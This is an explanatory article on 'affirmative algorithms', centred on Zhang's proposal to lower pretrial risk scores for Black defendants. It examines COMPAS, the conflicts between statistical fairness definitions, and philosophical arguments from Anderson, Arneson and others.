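# Affirmative algorithms: adjusting automated decisions in favour of marginalised groups

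## What an affirmative algorithm is

An affirmative algorithm is a decision system that deliberately favours a marginalised group to reduce its disadvantage. The name comes from affirmative action, the American term for hiring and admissions policies with the same purpose. Researchers have discussed such systems for job interviews and housing loans, but the fullest proposal concerns American courts, where judges consult computed risk scores when deciding whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Marilyn Zhang argues that courts that use these scores should lower them for Black defendants.

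Suppose the police arrest two men, one Black and one white, in the same city on the same charge. They are the same age and have the same number of prior arrests. A conventional tool does not take race as an input, so it gives both men the same score, say a 45% chance of committing another offence if released. If the cut-off is 40%, the tool recommends detaining both. An affirmative tool starts with the same 45% but subtracts seven points from the Black man's score. This lowers his score to 38%, so the tool recommends releasing him and detaining the white man. (A cut-off of 47% for Black defendants and 40% for everyone else would have the same effect.) The percentages are illustrative. Zhang proposes a score "slightly more lenient" than that of a white defendant with the same number of prior arrests, and leaves the size of the reduction to each jurisdiction.

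Whether the white man has a complaint depends partly on what the scores measure and partly on which idea of equality one holds.

### From a score to a recommendation

A threshold converts a risk score, which is an estimate, into the yes-or-no answer a court needs. If a defendant's score is above the threshold, the tool marks them high risk and recommends detention. Otherwise, it recommends release. The judge still makes the decision. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the tool's recommendation and what the defendant would do if released.

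| | Would reoffend if released | Would not reoffend if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked high risk** | True positive | False positive: detention without need |
| **Marked low risk** | False negative: release, then a new offence | True negative |

Researchers cannot observe the whole table because they cannot know what detained people would have done if released. Most studies of accuracy therefore look only at people whom courts released.

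Each column of the table has its own error rate. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool marks high risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it marks low risk.

In a calibrated tool, a score of 45% corresponds to the same chance of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to. Predictive parity is the equivalent for yes-or-no labels, and it holds when the label "high risk" is right equally often in every group. A tool has equal selection rates when it recommends detention for the same share of each group. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, this typically requires a different threshold for each group.

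The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use, showed why nobody can have all of these at once. In 2016 ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had marked Black defendants high risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, and several academics replied that a high-risk label implied a similar probability of reoffending for both races. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) sets out the two claims, both of which were correct.

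Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that could be with one line of algebra. Write $p$ for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of high-risk labels that turn out right, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Of every 100 people, $100p$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a fraction $1-FNR$ of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-PPV)/PPV$ people wrongly. Dividing the number of people wrongly flagged by the $100(1-p)$ who would not reoffend gives the false positive rate (FPR). So if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different $p$, their FPRs must differ.

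In Chouldechova's data, $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Imagine a tool that is right in 60% of its high-risk labels and misses 40% of reoffenders, in both groups alike. Its false positive rate comes out at about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. It also marks 51% of Black defendants high risk and 39% of white defendants, so the selection rates differ too. Moving the thresholds can close one of these gaps, but at least one other will remain or open up. Green gives two exceptions to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, both very rare: a tool that predicts perfectly, and groups that reoffend at the same rate. (Even a perfect tool would fail on equal selection rates, since it would mark exactly the reoffenders, and one group has more of them.)

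Zhang defines the false positive rate as the share of *detained* defendants who would not have committed a crime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses similar wording. This quantity is $1-PPV$, not the standard false positive rate. In the same example it is 40% for both groups, so the racial gap disappears. Yet Zhang relies on ProPublica's finding that the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants, which holds only on the standard definition, the share of people who would not have reoffended whom the tool marks high risk. Zhang's false negative rate has a similar problem. It is the share of released defendants who reoffend, whereas the standard rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool marks low risk. Zhang's argument still holds if the standard rates are used instead.

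### Formal and substantive equality

Formal equality means treating like cases alike by applying the same rule to everyone. The affirmative tool seems to fail that standard because it gives two men with the same record different recommendations. The substantive standard is whether a rule leaves people equal in fact, given their different starting positions.

Green illustrates the difference with college admissions. A college that accurately assesses applicants' grades and test scores, and considers nothing else, satisfies formal equality. But American schools give Black and white children unequal opportunities to earn those grades, so applying the same standard to everyone carries the inequality into the next stage of life. Rosalie Abella, a retired justice of the Supreme Court of Canada, made the same point in a conversation that Harvard Law School reported, saying that if everyone gets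 the same treatment, the person in the wheelchair gets no ramp.

The ramp is the easier case because it takes nothing from people who can use the stairs, whereas a college place given to one applicant is a place another does not get. Bail resembles the ramp in this respect, because releasing the Black defendant does not send the white defendant to jail; he would have gone there under the conventional tool as well. He can still object to being treated less favourably than the Black defendant, and the public can object to any added crime.

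Formal equality, which requires treating like cases alike, also depends on which cases count as alike. It points towards calibration if defendants are alike when they are equally likely to reoffend, and towards equal error rates if they are alike when they go on to behave in the same way. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could therefore appeal to formal equality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

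American lawyers argue over a related pair of principles. Anticlassification is the principle that government should not sort people by race or similar traits, whatever the purpose. Antisubordination is the principle that law should end the lower status of oppressed groups, and that sorting people to that end can be legitimate. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) describe a sharp shift in American case law from antisubordination towards anticlassification, which makes almost any tool that includes a racial adjustment legally vulnerable.

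Formal equality tends to go with anticlassification, and substantive equality with antisubordination. But the choice between formal and substantive equality is about what equality is, while the choice between anticlassification and antisubordination is about what the law may do about it. Someone can want substantive equality and still favour anticlassification because they doubt that officials can reliably tell helpful sorting from harmful sorting.

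Legal systems mix formal and substantive equality. European Union law bans direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on grounds such as sex or race, and this ban is mostly a matter of formal equality. It also goes part of the way towards substantive equality by banning indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer who sets new salaries by past salaries. The rule is the same for men and women but preserves the pay gap between them, so it could count as indirect discrimination.

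### How the name came into use

Legal scholars were the first to discuss the idea, calling it "algorithmic affirmative action". Stetson University, describing its law faculty's research, defines this as actively using variables like race or sex to reach some mathematical measure of fairness. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal*, examines its legality mainly under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute.

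Ho and Xiang, who address the constitutional question, observe that much of what engineers call bias mitigation amounts to a racial adjustment. For example, a lender might set different credit-score cut-offs for Black and white applicants to equalise some rate between them. The engineer considers this a repair, but a judge may treat it like a university adding points to an application because of the applicant's race. Ho and Xiang therefore use "affirmative" mainly to describe a legal risk. They ask whether any such technique could survive in court, and conclude that it could where the adjustment matches discrimination traceable to the institution making the adjustment.

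Zhang turned the phrase into a moral proposal, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory that equality consists in people standing to one another as equals. Zhang argues that detention does more damage in Black communities because of the injustice already there. Zhang therefore treats having fewer Black defendants in detention as a requirement of fairness in its own right, whereas in Ho and Xiang's examples the racial adjustment is a means to some fairness measure or a remedy for an institution's own conduct. Zhang mentions the earlier legal uses in a footnote and presents the paper as the first comprehensive ethical defence of such tools in pretrial decisions.

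Two papers are called *Affirmative Algorithms*, and they disagree about how large the adjustment should be. Ho and Xiang present their limit as a safeguard against correcting too much, while Zhang holds that courts need to overcorrect for bias in the data.

Later writers used the term more loosely. Minow (2023), in *Equality, Equity, and Algorithms*, takes from Abella's work the principle that decision makers should resist considering race where it serves to harm historically disadvantaged groups, but may consider it to remedy exclusion or economic disadvantage. This principle would permit either a small correction or a large preference, and it does not settle which a court should adopt. In the same year, Anna-Lena Theus wrote of "affirmative algorithmic futures", by which she meant something broader still, a way of designing systems that draws on the social sciences. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and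 colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, cite all four of these works as support for affirmative algorithms, which they define as algorithms that explicitly prioritise historically marginalised groups. This definition fits Zhang's proposal well but Ho and Xiang's rather badly, since a bank that undoes the effect of its own past discrimination is not necessarily prioritising any group.

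### Correcting, equalising and favouring

Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks that applying the affirmative-action label to every design that takes race into account does harm. The label brings a heavy legal burden of justification and suggests that the algorithm was neutral until somebody considered race. The Dutch dating app Breeze illustrates this concern. Its developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether adjusting their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others would be preferential treatment. The Institute said that it would not, and that Breeze had a duty to take measures.

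Some adjustments only correct biased data. Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests, and where police watch one group more closely, arrests overstate that group's offending. Similarly, a tool that uses past spending to estimate medical need will underestimate the needs of patients who had trouble getting care. Weerts and colleagues say the best remedy is to measure something closer to what one wants to know or, where that is impossible, to model the bias explicitly. They regard such corrections as close to formal equality. This seems right, because if police stop one of the two men more often than the other, the same number of arrests does not mean the same conduct, so the two cases were never alike. Lima and colleagues' examples of affirmative algorithms include one such correction, a cancer-risk tool that takes account of demographic group because doctors have underdiagnosed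 minorities in the past. The adjustment makes the tool more accurate without favouring any group.

Equalising a statistic is a different approach. The designer usually accepts the measured rates of reoffending, picks a quantity such as the false positive rate, and adjusts the thresholds until it is equal across groups. Who gains depends on the quantity chosen. Equalising false positive rates would have helped Black defendants scored by COMPAS, while predictive parity would have changed nothing for them. When measured rates differ, a designer can equalise selection rates or error rates only by treating people with similar risk differently, which is why Weerts and colleagues compare such methods to hidden quotas.

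Zhang's proposal goes further than matching scores to real risk or equalising rates between groups. Zhang writes that the tool should release more Black defendants even if the arrest data were perfectly unbiased. Even if a court could foresee exactly who would reoffend, the tool would still release some Black defendants who were going to commit minor crimes. Zhang would stop increasing releases at the level of crime that would itself begin to deprive residents of what they need to live as equals, such as safety in their own neighbourhood, but does not put a number on that level.

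In a single case these aims can be hard to tell apart. Suppose three of the seven points taken off the Black man's score make up for heavier policing. Correction alone would then lower his score from 45% to 42%, which is still above the cut-off, and the tool would recommend detention. The other four points, which get him released, need a different justification. But this split is an assumption. As Weerts and colleagues point out, no one can tell from the data alone how much of a gap between groups comes from faulty measurement and how much reflects a real difference produced by an unequal society. People may therefore see the same seven points as correction or as preference, depending on how much of the gap they blame on policing. Evidence about policing from outside the dataset could help settle part of that disagreement. Without it, a designer who means only to correct the data may overcorrect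 and favour a group unintentionally.

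## Relational equality and basic capabilities

A court that lowers a Black defendant's score by more than is needed to correct for faulty arrest data needs an account of what it owes him. Zhang takes this account from Elizabeth Anderson. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argued that recent philosophers were wrong to look for equality in how much money, opportunity or happiness each person has, instead of in how people treat one another. Philosophers call this view relational equality, and Anderson calls her version democratic equality.

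### The complaint against compensating bad luck

Anderson was criticising luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for undeserved misfortune. The view is attractive partly because nobody deserves their genes or their parents. Its defenders, including Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson, distinguish brute luck, such as a disability from birth, from option luck, such as the result of a gamble someone chose to take. They hold that society should compensate people for bad brute luck but not for bad option luck.

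Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism abandons some people. A man who turns down health insurance and then needs emergency care has lost a gamble, so a strict luck egalitarian would let him go untreated. Most luck egalitarians reject this and would make him buy insurance for his own good, which in Anderson's view amounts to telling him that he is too stupid to run his own life. Anderson would tax everyone to fund emergency care, including his, because she thinks citizens owe it to one another whatever they have chosen.

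Luck egalitarians also help people for an insulting reason. If the state pays people because their talents are worth so little, it endorses a low opinion of them. Officials would also have to pry into people's choices. Suppose a soldier starts smoking in the army and later develops lung cancer. To decide whether he deserves free treatment, officials have to judge whether he should have held out against his comrades, the advertisers and the strain of combat, and whether he tried hard enough to quit after the war. Anderson thinks this would teach people to present themselves as helpless.

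A risk tool based on luck egalitarianism would have the same problem, because it would have to estimate how much of each defendant's record was due to bad luck and how much was his own doing. Zhang's tool does not make this estimate, because its leniency is based on the institutions around defendants.

### Standing as equals

Anderson starts from the hierarchies that egalitarian movements have opposed, which rank some people above others by birth, race, sex or caste. The negative aim of equality is therefore to end oppression, so that nobody dominates, exploits, marginalises, demeans or uses violence against others. The positive aim is a democratic community in which everyone can take part in discussion and be heard without having to "bow and scrape".

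A theory of equality needs to aim at both equal citizenship and freedom from oppression. Anderson points out that a concern for equal citizenship alone would give no grounds for condemning forced genital cutting, by which men control women's sexuality in private. A theory concerned only with escaping oppression could not explain what is wrong with the glass ceiling that keeps women out of top executive jobs, since these women are already fairly privileged. Anderson objects to the glass ceiling because people cannot be equals in civil society unless careers are open to talent.

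Standing as equals also limits the reasons that people may give one another. Anderson borrows Cohen's test that a reason for an economic policy must justify it even when anyone affected gives that reason to anyone else affected. Some luck egalitarians would deny compensation to injured miners because they chose a dangerous job. Anderson asks how that reason would sound coming from the people who use the metal and who, in effect, commissioned the miners to take the risk.

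The same test can be applied to an affirmative tool. A court would have to tell the white man in the earlier example roughly that his risk is the same as the other man's, but that jailing the other man would do more damage where that man lives. Anderson most wants to avoid ranking people as inferior, and this reason does not imply that either man is inferior. It is harder to say whether the white man could reasonably reject it.

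### Equal resources, unequal ability

Anderson uses the capability approach of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to describe what people need to stand as equals. In Sen's terms, functionings are the things a person manages to do or be, such as being healthy, literate or mobile. Capabilities are the functionings a person can actually achieve, given their body, means and surroundings. For example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally hungry, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat.

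Two people with the same travel allowance may not be equally able to get around. One can walk and takes the bus to work. The other cannot use her legs and stays at home because the allowance does not cover a specially adapted van. Anderson concludes that equality of capability may require an unequal division of resources. More money may not be enough either, because even with the van she could not get into an office that has stairs and no ramp. Capabilities depend on buildings, public services and other people's attitudes as well as on what someone owns.

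This step makes the theory useful to Zhang, because if the same allowance can leave two people with different abilities, the same court decision can too.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities that every nation should secure, including health and bodily integrity. Nussbaum (2014) describes the list as intentionally demanding and grounds it in respect for human dignity. On this view, people who have to go without something on the list suffer an injustice, which a government could not excuse just by pointing to larger gains for others. Anderson arrives at a similar guarantee by asking instead what citizens of a democracy owe one another.

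### Which capabilities are basic, and how much is enough

On Anderson's account, a capability is basic if people need it to escape oppression or to function as equal citizens, however much or little they want it. Literacy is basic because someone who cannot read is at a disadvantage in nearly every part of civil society. Anderson does not think that society owes card lessons to people who care a great deal about playing well, since a poor card player is not oppressed and can vote, work and go about in public like anyone else.

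Anderson groups the basic capabilities under three roles.

| Role | What a person needs access to |
|---|---|
| Human being | Food, shelter, clothing and medical care; freedom of thought and movement; the confidence to judge for oneself |
| Participant in cooperative production | Education, free choice of occupation, the right to make contracts, fair value for one's work |
| Citizen of a democracy | The vote and free speech; public spaces, transport and communications; private space; the ability to appear in public without shame |

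Relational equality guarantees everyone enough of the basic capabilities, but only sometimes equal amounts. Everyone must have the same number of votes, but they need only as much literacy as their society demands. In the United States, that means being able to read English, not knowing foreign languages or having a doctorate in literature. People are entitled to decent food that others would consider fit for a person to eat, but not to gourmet meals. Taking an extra minute to get into city hall does not make a wheelchair user less than an equal citizen.

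Anderson guarantees people access to basic capabilities, which they are free not to use. For example, someone may join a religious group that stays out of politics. The state may also expect people who can work to earn their income. The guarantee lasts for life, so a bad decision at twenty does not cancel it.

Under a standard of "enough", a designer aims for everyone to have the basic capabilities, rather than for courts to detain equal shares of Black and white defendants. If detention no longer left anyone in a Black neighbourhood short of a basic capability, Zhang's reason for leniency would lapse even if the rates still differed. Equal rates would not meet the standard if some people still lacked a basic capability. Zhang's example is the algorithm that Los Angeles County uses to decide which homeless people get housing. There are too few homes, so however the algorithm ranks people,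 some stay on the street and lack a basic capability. On Anderson's theory, the county has to find more housing, because a lottery with equal chances would still leave some people without it.

Anderson's one exception to the guarantee is that people can lose basic liberties by committing a crime, though even convicted criminals keep their claim to food, shelter and medical care. This matters for bail because a court that detains people before trial takes their liberty before anyone has convicted them. Anderson does allow force in defence against violence, which might justify detaining a defendant who seems likely to attack a witness, but would hardly justify detaining one who seems likely to shoplift.

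The guarantee of basic liberties protects white and Black defendants equally, so taken alone it is an argument for detaining fewer people of every race. Zhang grants that abolishing pretrial detention might be fairest. To justify a *racial* adjustment with Anderson's theory, Zhang also needs the premise that detention does more harm in Black communities, which is an empirical claim.

### Affirmative action as integration

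Zhang also cites Anderson to support the claim that treating like cases differently can be just. In *Integration, Affirmative Action, and Strict Scrutiny* (2002), Anderson defended racial preferences in hiring and university admissions as a way to bring Black Americans into institutions that remained segregated in practice. At the 1980 census, 68% of Black residents in the thirty metropolitan areas where most Black Americans lived would have had to move to produce an even racial mix. By 2000, the figure for all American metropolitan areas was 65%.

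Segregation does harm even where nobody discriminates. Anderson cites research from the 1990s in which at least 60% of employers frequently advertised jobs through informal networks, typically by word of mouth among existing staff. If those staff are white and have few Black friends or neighbours, Black workers do not hear about the jobs. Segregation also multiplies the effect of any discrimination. When a firm turns a woman away because she is Black, her neighbours lose someone who could have told them about vacancies or recommended them to the owner. That loss would barely affect people with plenty of other contacts, but in a segregated neighbourhood where few residents have such contacts, its effects spread and last.

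If segregation is the problem, an employer can help to solve it without having caused it, and the best people to prefer are those who can do most to reduce it. Anderson calls them agents of integration. They tell their families and neighbours about opportunities, and by doing the job well they weaken their colleagues' stereotypes. This explains why affirmative action usually goes to relatively well-qualified members of a group, which would seem perverse if the purpose were to compensate those who suffered most. It also limits the size of the preference, because agents of integration must be able to do the job. Anderson would therefore depart only slightly from ordinary standards of merit when hiring, and would not accept a lower standard of performance afterwards.

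Much of this applies to an automated hiring tool. An employer could give Black applicants a few extra points and check afterwards that the people it hired perform as well as others. But Anderson wants a critical mass of Black employees, because people tend to see a lone Black employee as a representative of a race and come to see the members of a larger group as individuals. A scoring tool rates applicants one at a time, so a fixed bonus might bring in too few Black employees one year and more than integration requires a few years later. Someone would have to keep revising the bonus and eventually remove it.

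Bail is a worse fit than hiring. A hiring preference brings people into an institution that would otherwise lack them, whereas a released defendant returns to his own neighbourhood, which may be as segregated as before. At best, release lets him keep a place he already has, such as a job in a mixed workplace. Anderson's account of how harm spreads fits bail better. A man in jail, for example, cannot tell his neighbours about job vacancies. Zhang similarly argues that high rates of incarceration wear down a whole neighbourhood.

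But race has a different role in the two arguments. Anderson stresses that race is not a stand-in for something else in integration, since the aim is for people of different races to work and study together. In Zhang's argument, the harm depends on how many of a defendant's neighbours are already locked up, and race is only a rough guide to that. A race-based adjustment would benefit a Black defendant from a prosperous suburb but not a white defendant from a heavily incarcerated neighbourhood. Anderson's defence of affirmative action supports the view that unequal treatment can serve equality, but it does not show that a bail tool should use race rather than neighbourhood.

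### Arneson's criticisms

Arneson (1999) replied to Anderson's article, conceding that it made good objections to several luck egalitarian theories, including some that Arneson had defended. Arneson proposed a version meant to withstand those objections. Its core is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Arneson adds that it matters more if the recipient is less to blame for being badly off. Prioritarians can judge how badly someone's life is going without comparing it with anyone else's, so Arneson sees no basis for charging them with envy or pity.

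One of Arneson's criticisms concerns people who already have enough. Suppose a change in tax policy will hurt either people far above Anderson's threshold or people only just above it. Arneson thinks that justice obviously favours sparing the poorer group, whereas democratic equality gives no reason to favour either. Anderson's article contains a partial answer. How much income inequality is acceptable above the threshold depends on how easily the rich can turn money into status or political influence, because when this is easy, the gap threatens equal standing. The glass ceiling case also shows that Anderson does not ignore the better-off. But if the extra money buys only nicer holidays, Arneson is right that the theory gives no reason to spare the poorer group, and many people will find that hard to accept.

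This gap limits how far the theory can justify affirmative algorithms. The theory supports them most clearly in decisions about bail, housing and basic schooling. It gives a bank much less reason to favour a group in lending for second homes, unless the pattern of lending marks that group as inferior.

Arneson has the opposite worry about people below the threshold, that the guarantee is too strict. Some people will fall short however much society spends on them, and others could reach the threshold only at enormous cost. Society has to weigh costs and benefits, and Arneson thinks democratic equality leaves little room for that. Anderson limits the total cost by guaranteeing only access to a short list of goods. A lifelong smoker, for example, gets treatment for lung cancer but no compensation for lost enjoyment. But this does not tell a Los Angeles housing official which of two homeless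 people should have the last flat, and building more homes would not settle the immediate decision. Algorithms that ration scarce goods face this problem constantly, so Arneson's criticism seems sound in their case. A rule that gives priority to the worst off would at least produce a ranking.

The threshold is also vague. Anderson writes that "enough" varies with culture, climate and individual circumstances, and that voters may decide which capabilities matter more where the idea of equal standing does not settle it. This is reasonable for a legislature, which can debate and amend, but a risk tool needs a specific number from the day it goes into use. A court could not use Anderson's theory to determine whether to take off three points or seven.

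Arneson's deepest disagreement is about what ultimately matters. If people lived as perfect equals but had miserable lives that some inequality could have improved, Arneson would introduce the inequality. For Arneson, relationships matter because of how they affect the quality of people's lives. Anderson replies to an earlier version of this view with an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A man might prefer help with building a temple to his god over being decently fed, but that does not give him a stronger claim on his neighbours for the temple than for the food. What people owe one another need not match what would make each of them happiest. The example works well against a theory based on preferences, but less well against Arneson's 1999 view, which measures well-being by what is objectively worthwhile in a life. On that view, the man's enthusiasm for the temple would not settle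 how much it contributes to his well-being.

Arneson and Anderson also disagree about blame. Arneson imagines a park rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in a blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly took a hard route, or drunken hikers who ignored the rangers' warnings. The risks and the number of lives are the same for each group. Most people would save the children, and Arneson takes this to show that responsibility matters in itself. Because the facts are already known, the example avoids Anderson's objection that officials must pry into people's lives to judge responsibility. The example is persuasive when the facts are known, but it is less helpful to a court, which rarely knows how far a defendant's record reflects his choices. Arneson accepts that institutions without such information must rely on stand-ins, and he allows that Anderson's ideals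 might be a reasonably good way to put prioritarian values into practice.

A prioritarian could also support some affirmative algorithms, but would treat race only as evidence of how badly off someone is. If a tool had better evidence, such as a defendant's income and housing, the prioritarian would leave race out. Group membership matters more in Anderson's theory, because people are stigmatised and segregated as members of a group, and this can happen to a rich Black man too.

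### Political equality and reparation

Someone who rejects Anderson's theory can still defend using algorithms to favour a group. Simons and Frankel (2022), in *A More Equal Future?*, base their argument on political equality. They want every organisation that uses predictive tools to help secure the conditions for a healthy democracy, and they think the law's focus on non-discrimination hinders this.

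Simons and Frankel's main example is a social media company that shows each user the job adverts they are most likely to click on. Women on the platform click more on short-term service and administrative jobs, and men on longer-term manual jobs that pay better. The company did not create this pattern, but its system learns it and shows women worse-paid jobs. Women then click on those adverts, and the clicks become new training data. Leaving gender out of the model does not help, because other data about users correlate with it. The engineers find that the best way to narrow the gap is to include gender, but the company's lawyers tell them that American law forbids it. Simons and Frankel conclude that in some cases the company has no neutral option, and must either set out to reduce the inequality or accept that its system will entrench it.

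Simons and Frankel's political equality is close to Anderson's view in its concern with power between groups, but the two differ on who decides what equality demands. Anderson derives a list of capabilities from the idea of equal citizenship and leaves voters to settle what the list does not. Simons and Frankel start from Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike and unlike cases differently, and add that citizens in a democracy never finish arguing about which likenesses matter. This makes political equality more flexible, because it can apply to the job adverts without anyone having to show that a woman who sees worse ones has fallen below a threshold. It is also less definite, and a majority that cared little about a minority could use the same process to decide that no adjustment was due.

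On a reparative view, an institution favours a group because it, or the society it belongs to, wronged that group and has not made good the loss. Ho and Xiang's proposal to match an adjustment to an institution's own past discrimination follows this reasoning. It bases the size of the adjustment on the size of the wrong, whereas Anderson's theory leaves open how large the adjustment should be.

Anderson thinks this poorly describes affirmative action as universities and employers practise it. Many of these institutions never discriminated against the people they now prefer, some of those people never suffered much discrimination, and the benefits go mostly to the best-placed members of the group. Anderson also doubts that any study could isolate one institution's share of the harm. A college that once turned Black students away lowered their incomes and so their children's chances, but so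 did landlords, employers and ordinary misfortune. The wrongdoer also cannot always repair the damage. An elementary school that neglected its Black pupils can do nothing for them once they are in high school, and if only the wrongdoer may act, the high school has to leave the harm in place.

Anderson replies in a footnote that a remedy for the whole group can do less injustice than no remedy, even though a few people receive something they were not due. This is so when nearly every member of the group has suffered from discrimination, any payment will fall short of the loss, and proving each case separately would cost so much that most victims would get nothing.

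Reparation and relational equality differ most clearly in edge cases. A family that the state robbed two generations ago still has a claim to reparation even if its members have since prospered and live as equals, but it has no claim under Anderson's theory. That theory would instead support a wheelchair user shut out by stairs, who has no claim to reparation because nobody built the stairs with ill intent. In bail decisions, reparation would fit best where the police themselves inflated Black defendants' records, because the courts would then be undoing damage from the same system. A lower risk score would be an odd way to compensate people for housing discrimination, because it would reach only those whom the police had arrested, and among them only those close to the cut-off.

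## Why equal accuracy can leave unequal harm

On Anderson's theory, a court should ask what its decisions do to people's basic capabilities. Most work on fair risk tools asks how often the tool is right. Zhang goes through six prominent statistical definitions of fairness and finds that five of them equalise some form of accuracy between groups. (The sixth equalises selection rates.) Zhang's case against relying on accuracy, and for an affirmative tool instead, runs as follows:

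1. Researchers judge a risk tool by rearrest, which is a poor record of offending.
2. They look only at the period before trial, so they miss crime that detention itself causes later.
3. A tool can be equally accurate for two groups while its most harmful errors fall mainly on one of them.
4. Even when errors are equally common in both groups, each one does more damage to a group that society has already wronged.
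5. A fair tool protects access to basic capabilities, and pretrial detention reduces that access more in Black communities than in white ones.
6. Up to a point, releasing more Black defendants would not cost anyone a basic capability.
7. So where courts use a risk tool, the fairest version detains fewer Black defendants than current tools do, and this would hold even if arrest data were unbiased.

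### Rearrest and the short horizon

Police watch some groups more closely than others, so rearrest is an uneven measure of reoffending. If 100 Black and 100 white defendants are released and 30 in each group commit a new offence, police might catch 18 of the Black offenders and 12 of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates would then be 18% and 12%, even though the true rates are equal, and a tool that predicts the records well would score Black defendants 50% higher on average. Testing the tool against the same records would not expose the mistake, because they contain the same error.

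Flawed evidence of offending is a good reason to distrust published accuracy figures, but a weaker reason to give up accuracy as a goal, since courts could look for better evidence. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data false from injustice whose effects are accurately recorded in the data. Better measurement would help good employees whose sexist managers give them poor reviews, but not pupils whose badly funded school has left them with weaker skills.

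Arrest records probably reflect both kinds of injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks it should be uncontroversial that part of the gap between groups is real, because if the disadvantage did any harm, an accurate tool would show a gap. The argument from rearrest therefore supports correcting the data, but Zhang needs other premises to argue for more than that.

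The usual test of accuracy also covers only the period before trial. Zhang cites two studies that link even a few days in jail with more offending afterwards. In a hypothetical group of 100 low-risk defendants, 10 would offend before trial if released. Detaining all 100 prevents those offences, but it also leads 15 people who would not otherwise have offended to do so over the next two years. Detention appears to improve safety up to the trial but reduce it over the whole period.

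Someone might ask whether, by the same reasoning, courts should jail defendants when jail would reduce their later offending. Zhang replies that liberty is the default and that a person awaiting trial is legally innocent, so detention needs a stronger justification than release. That seems right, but the argument doesn't depend on race. A low-risk white defendant can make it too, and it supports a longer time horizon for everyone.

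### Concentrating and compounding injustice

Even if courts solved both measurement problems, accuracy would still count two very different mistakes as equal. Suppose a tool wrongly detains 25 of every 100 Black defendants and wrongly releases 15, while for white defendants it wrongly detains 15 and wrongly releases 25. It is 60% accurate for both groups, which is roughly the figure for COMPAS. But a wrongly detained man loses his liberty, whereas a wrongly released man may lose nothing if nobody catches him.

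Zhang calls this concentrating injustice. The term draws on the philosopher Renée Jorgensen's principle that members of a group have a stronger complaint the more severe the risk of a false finding is and the more heavily it falls on them. The harm can begin before anyone makes a mistake. If people know that a surveillance system more often mistakes Black people for criminals, some will change where they go to avoid it, including people it would never have flagged.

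Even if unequal false positive rates follow from unequal rates of reoffending, they still harm Black defendants who would not have reoffended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Poor people who are good risks have trouble showing it, because they live in the same places and share many characteristics with people who are bad risks. An innocent person is then penalised for similarities they may have had no chance to avoid.

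Equalising the error rates would end the concentration. Zhang thinks a second problem, compounding injustice, would remain wherever the basic structure of society is unjust. The basic structure is John Rawls's term for the major institutions, such as the economy and the legal system, that distribute benefits and burdens. Following the philosopher Tommie Shelby, Zhang holds that America's basic structure is racially unjust because discrimination in jobs and housing has prolonged the effects of slavery and legal segregation. Each problem can be present or absent, which gives four scenarios, and the tool is equally accurate for both races in all of them.

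| | Just basic structure | Unjust basic structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal error rates** | Harm to individuals only | Compounding injustice |
| **More false positives for Black defendants** | Concentrating injustice | Both |

When a society's basic structure is just and a tool's error rates are equal across races, some people still go to jail needlessly, but neither race has a special complaint. If the society is just but the tool makes more false positives among Black defendants, equalising the error rates fully corrects the unfairness. Zhang places COMPAS in the bottom right cell, where the error rates are unequal and the society is unjust. Equalising the rates there only moves a court to the cell above, where the society is still unjust. The argument for an affirmative tool depends on that upper cell, because the designers have already equalised the error rates there.

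Zhang illustrates that cell with error rates of 20% for both races. Applying the Broward County reoffending rates of 51% and 39% gives the following results.

| Per 100 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly marked high risk | 41 | 31 |
| Wrongly marked high risk | 10 | 12 |
| Total marked high risk | 51 | 43 |

The tool is 80% accurate for both races. It makes slightly fewer false positives per 100 Black defendants, because a larger share of them would reoffend. So if Black communities are harmed more, either each detention must do more damage there or correct predictions must also count towards the harm.

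Zhang argues that each additional detention does more harm in a neighbourhood where more residents are already in jail. A neighbourhood can absorb the loss of a few adults, but when many are in jail, churches and neighbourhood associations fall apart and the people who remain have fewer contacts who can help them find work. Let $H(n)$ be the total harm to a neighbourhood with $n$ residents in jail. The harm of one more detention is $H(n+1)-H(n)$, and Zhang's argument requires this to grow as $n$ grows. If total harm rose in a straight line instead, a neighbourhood with 150 residents in jail would be far worse off than one with 20, but one more detention would hurt both equally. Showing that harm compounds therefore requires evidence that the harm per detention rises with $n$, not just evidence of high incarceration.

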